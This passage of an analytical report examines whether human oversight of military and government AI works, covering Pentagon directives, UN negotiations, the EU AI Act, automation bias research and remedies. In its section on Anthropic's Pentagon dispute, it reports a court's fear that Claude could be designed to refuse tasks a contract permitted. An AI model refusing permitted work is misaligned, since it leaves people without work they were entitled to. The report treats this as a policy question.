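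The centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 while developing an AI assistant that analyses information about civilians near military operations, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which draws on a then-unpublished Pentagon report. In an Army exercise, the assistant cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97 per cent. That could be very useful to a small team, and a defence official said that a related tool in Maven gave civilians better protection. But the time saved doesn't show whether the assessments were right, and nine people can check only a limited number of them.

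In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions that US forces had used against Iran. He also said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept notes that Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Many of those reports may be wrong or concern lawful attacks. Until somebody investigates them and records which strikes used AI, Central Command can't work out Maven's error rate or compare it with that of officers working without Maven.

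## Rules that require human judgement, and whether they work

Governments have written rules meant to bring human judgement into decisions as they are made. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, many states at the UN want "meaningful" human control of weapons, and the European Union wants people to oversee high-risk AI "effectively". None of them has set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum share of errors that a reviewer may miss, so an organisation can often comply just by including a person in the process.

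### The Pentagon's directive

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that designers must let the people in charge of such a weapon apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has explained that this wording requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. A commander who chooses a drone's search area in the morning may therefore already have exercised appropriate judgement over whatever it attacks that afternoon. Many people nevertheless think the directive requires a human to approve each attack. The department encourages that reading in a statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The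 U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that cites the directive as maintaining that an operator has always been in the loop.

The directive requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. It "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft identification experiments with Kahn and was then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive came into force, a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed this review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials later said reviews had started but declined to name the weapons. The prospect of a review may have discouraged some proposals, but nobody outside the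 department can tell whether it did.

The directive applies to weapons, so it largely leaves out software that recommends targets to a person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest update, on the grounds that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The CSIS proposal would bring Maven under the directive, but reviewers might then have to re-examine a targeting program every time its makers updated it.

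On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by late November. A week after the memorandum was signed, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect troops and allies if a rushed revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

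The military has also revised its targeting doctrine. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version approved in April 2026 describes an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, the person would move from in the loop to on the loop. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This reply describes current practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine's prediction.

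The department's own AI projects don't always follow its stated principles. Congress's audit office surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects about six tenets the department set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The division that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring matters because monitoring would show whether operators had stopped checking the system's output.

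### The UN talks

Meaningful human control is, in principle, a more demanding standard. Schwarz lists what its supporters usually include: a conscious and informed decision to use the weapon, adequate information about the target and the surroundings, a predictable and well-tested system, trained operators, and enough time to intervene. By these standards, an officer who has 20 seconds to decide and no access to the underlying evidence is not in control, even if she can approve or stop the attack.

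States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that decides by consensus. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028* in Banner and Backbone, a newsletter that summarises other outlets' reporting. Some governments would not accept the word "negotiate", and on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

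It left open whether the instrument will be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

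Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block the result in 2028. Diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) said Russia's procedural objections had already led to cancelled sessions. Some observers want states to prepare for a process outside the convention. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got treaties that way, in 1997 and 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stricter than one agreed within the convention, but it would probably not bind the armies that have the most of these weapons.

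The public favours a rule of this kind, though only up to a point. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Respondents supported lethal uses less than non-lethal ones, and their support fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. But people who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were not generally hostile to the other uses, and the best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was beneficial in general. The public is therefore least uneasy about systems that leave the last step to a human, which is where techno-authority is most likely. Respondents who accept a strike that a person has approved presumably assume that the person examined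 the evidence.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

European legislators paid more attention to how reviewers think. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a company that makes a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

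The experiments on reliance suggest that awareness helps a little. After training on automation bias, Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions but overlooked as many events as before. The Act has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law makes an exception for police or border authorities. If each checker misses 40 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16 per cent, but the second checker adds nothing if they miss the same ones. Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals, but they worked side by side, so checking separately may make a real difference.

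These duties were due to apply in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, welfare and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could buy a system like Lavender without following Article 14. A tool like VioGén would probably be high-risk, because the Act lists systems that help police assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim. The Act probably would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as dividing an annual income by 26.

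### Whether a person can have this kind of control

Schwarz doubts that better wording would solve the problem. She argues that AI weapons undermine, in three ways, the conditions that human control depends on.

The cognitive limits come from the way an operator works with an interface. The US Army designed ATLAS, a targeting aid for armoured vehicles, to help crews find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. Crews choose from a list of "objects of interest" that the software presents. The list directs their attention, so they can easily overlook a person it leaves out. The epistemic limits concern what people can know. Schwarz writes that someone can tell a neural network what result to aim for but can't necessarily follow how it gets there. The temporal limits come from the difference in speed between machine processing and human thought, which had worried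 Wiener in 1960. Schwarz rejects the assumption that a weapon is a tool waiting for its user's instructions, and describes the operator as one interacting part of a larger system.

The cognitive claim has the most experimental support, although the experiments tested factual judgements rather than moral ones. The epistemic claim is too strong if it means that nobody can control a system without understanding its inner workings. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. A commander could likewise rely on a system's measured error rate, but she would need separate evidence to judge whether the system is wrong about a particular house.

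As for time, a crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds, but planners reviewing a fixed target, such as the building at Minab, choose how much to allow. If the three limits come with any AI weapon, no oversight rule can work and the only remedy is not to use them, but a rule can change the limits if they come mostly from the interfaces, staffing and deadlines that armies choose. The evidence suggests that the limits come mostly from these choices when targets are fixed, and from the weapons themselves when targets move fast.

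### Graded control and advance directives

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian lawyer and a philosopher of science, accept that one standard can't suit every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they build on a scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey devised:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
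3. The software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

They would require the stricter levels by default, because nobody can be sure how an autonomous weapon will behave, and would allow exceptions only if states agreed on a list. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would be an obvious candidate. At every level, a person must be able to stop an attack from going wrong, a court must be able to hold that person responsible, and the decision to harm people must remain with a moral agent.

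This answers part of Schwarz's argument, because it stops armies from using a good case for automation at sea to justify automation in a city. But the levels describe who does what without measuring how well they do it. An officer who picks ten names from a list of 200 in five minutes is at level 2, and may exercise less judgement than an air defence officer at level 4 who has been watching a quiet sky for an hour. To prevent this, states would also have to specify the time and evidence required at each level.

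Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes that commanders deliberate before an operation. The model is the advance care directive, in which a patient decides which treatments she would accept if she could no longer speak for herself. A commander would similarly record, with legal advice and time to think, what an autonomous system may do and under what conditions. This deals well with the shortage of time during an operation, and it could produce better decisions than an exhausted officer would make then.

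Signing a directive in advance makes the commander's shortage of knowledge worse, because facts change after she signs. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that something will invalidate the directive, such as refugees moving into a building. The chance that it still holds is 89 per cent after six hours, but only 62 per cent after a day. A directive would therefore need a short expiry time and a condition that makes the system stop when it detects a change. The comparison with a patient's advance directive also has a moral weakness, because the commander's directive concerns strangers who have consented to nothing, rather than her own body.

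### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and sorted them into three approaches. Some restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, some require that an official be free to override the computer, and some require that the official's involvement be meaningful. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. Officials tend to follow bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse.

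A ban on relying solely on AI is the easiest rule to satisfy without changing how people work. The US Department of Homeland Security still forbids its staff to rely solely on AI output for arrests, searches or refusals of benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. But an officer who glances at a match and agrees with it arguably isn't relying on AI alone. The revised policy also lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including prohibitions, if the exception is lawful and the reasons are recorded.

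Green's second claim is that human oversight can legitimise a flawed system. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can say that an official always makes the final decision, and can blame the official if something goes wrong. He discusses Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced in 2013 after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose maker kept its formula secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using such scores, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits and did not treat the scores as decisive. The court accepted a program that the defendant could not examine partly because judges kept their discretion.

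The case shows that a court can reason this way, but not how often agencies buy a bad system because they expect human review to excuse it. Human overseers do sometimes catch errors, as officers did when they rejected false missile warnings in 1979 and 1983. Green's proposal doesn't depend on how often either happens. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before deployment. Under such a rule, Spain would have had to test whether police officers correct VioGén's mistakes before relying on them to do so. Testing would have delayed deployment, and if VioGén does reduce repeat attacks, some women would have gone without its protection in the meantime.

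### Limits set by a supplier

In 2026 a supplier's contract terms became the most contested limit on military AI. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025. Two months later, the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to a court filing reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It would still not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

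The Pentagon held that it may use technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that operational decisions belong to the military. In his reply, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he said that the two limits concerned "high-level usage areas" and that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which led to two court cases.

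On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She found that officials had punished the company for publicly criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* adds that she found no back door through which Anthropic could reach models in national security systems. She also wrote that the Department of Defense was free to choose another vendor.

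On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies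 can use Claude.

Whether a company should have such a veto is a separate question from whether the government punished it lawfully. The best argument against a veto is that voters can remove a government and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can do the same to a chief executive. A company that forbids autonomous weapons might later forbid something necessary, and a commander can't plan around software that may block a task during a battle. The argument for a veto is that a supplier has tested its product and may know better than the buyer where it fails. A limit that both parties read before signing also takes nothing from the buyer, who can choose another supplier.

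It therefore seems defensible to let a supplier decline a use at the outset, but not to let it alter or disable software that troops already depend on. Trump's June memorandum goes further than that distinction requires. It tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy.

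The two limits would have done little about techno-authority in any case. Maven was reportedly running Claude during the Iran war, and an officer who approved its targets without checking them would have broken neither limit. A supplier's refusal also has no effect if a competitor accepts the job, but Congress could apply one rule to every supplier. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, but Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House version defers more to the Pentagon and that final passage is uncertain.

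### Specific remedies and their costs

A more practical approach is to change the reviewer's working conditions, for example by making her record her own judgement before she sees the system's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other ways of making people think first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, though participants disliked the most effective ones. Answering first is only a partial remedy. The cadets and members of the public who identified aircraft also answered first, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

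The main drawback of having analysts judge each case before they see the software's answer is the time it takes. If an unaided look takes five minutes, 100 targets a day will use more than eight hours of an analyst's work. The rule may also reduce accuracy, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may resist good advice. And if the files come from a list of recommended targets, the reviewer knows the software's answer before she opens them. To prevent this, the army would have to mix in cases that the software had not recommended, without telling her which they were.

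Requiring written reasons takes less effort to introduce. Professional pilots were no more careful when researchers told them they would be accountable, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But the rule can easily backfire if officials must explain only their disagreements with the system, because agreeing is then quicker. Requiring reasons for both agreements and disagreements takes a minute or two per case, and longer if auditors read them.

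A cap on cases per hour has a precedent in medicine. US regulations allow a laboratory worker to examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work, and require laboratories to recheck at least a tenth of the smears that appear normal. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after reports that overworked staff were missing cancers. No trial has tested a comparable cap for targeting, and scores in the missile-planning experiment were not significantly worse under time pressure, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

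Limiting how many cases each reviewer handles may be less of a burden than armies assume. At six cases an hour, reviewing the thousand targets of the Iran war's first day would take 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. That covers only one stage of review, and the reviewers would need to be qualified. A cap would be dangerous in air defence, where missiles still need a response after the limit is reached, and it would let some mobile launchers escape.

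Audit logs take almost no time during an operation, but they don't protect the person in the house that night. They can help later if someone uses them to measure how often reviewers catch errors and then changes the system or the staffing. That work requires staff, and the Pentagon's responsible AI division had three people.

A right to contest a decision can correct errors that a reviewer missed, because the person affected often has information that the system lacks. Australians who had kept old payslips could show that they owed no welfare debt. For the right to work, people must know that a decision exists, be able to see the basis for it, and not have to pay until their challenge is decided. The agency must also apply a successful challenge to everyone in the same position, which the Australian agency did not do for years. Challenges cause delay, take up staff time and let dishonest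 claimants keep some money for longer. The right is almost useless in war, because the person targeted has the best evidence but usually doesn't learn of the decision until the attack.

The most reliable way to prevent deference on a question is to give the official no output to defer to. A legislature could forbid software to recommend a sentence, or an army could forbid it to label anyone a target. But where the question is factual and the software is good at answering it, a ban leads to more mistakes. In the earlier example of the analyst and the more accurate vehicle classifier, switching the classifier off would add 15 errors per 100 vehicles. A narrower ban would keep most of the software's benefit. The software could report the probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher and the age of the images it used, but could not rank the vehicle for attack or estimate how many deaths destroying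 it would justify. An officer would have to make those judgements herself, which would take longer, and she would sometimes make them badly.
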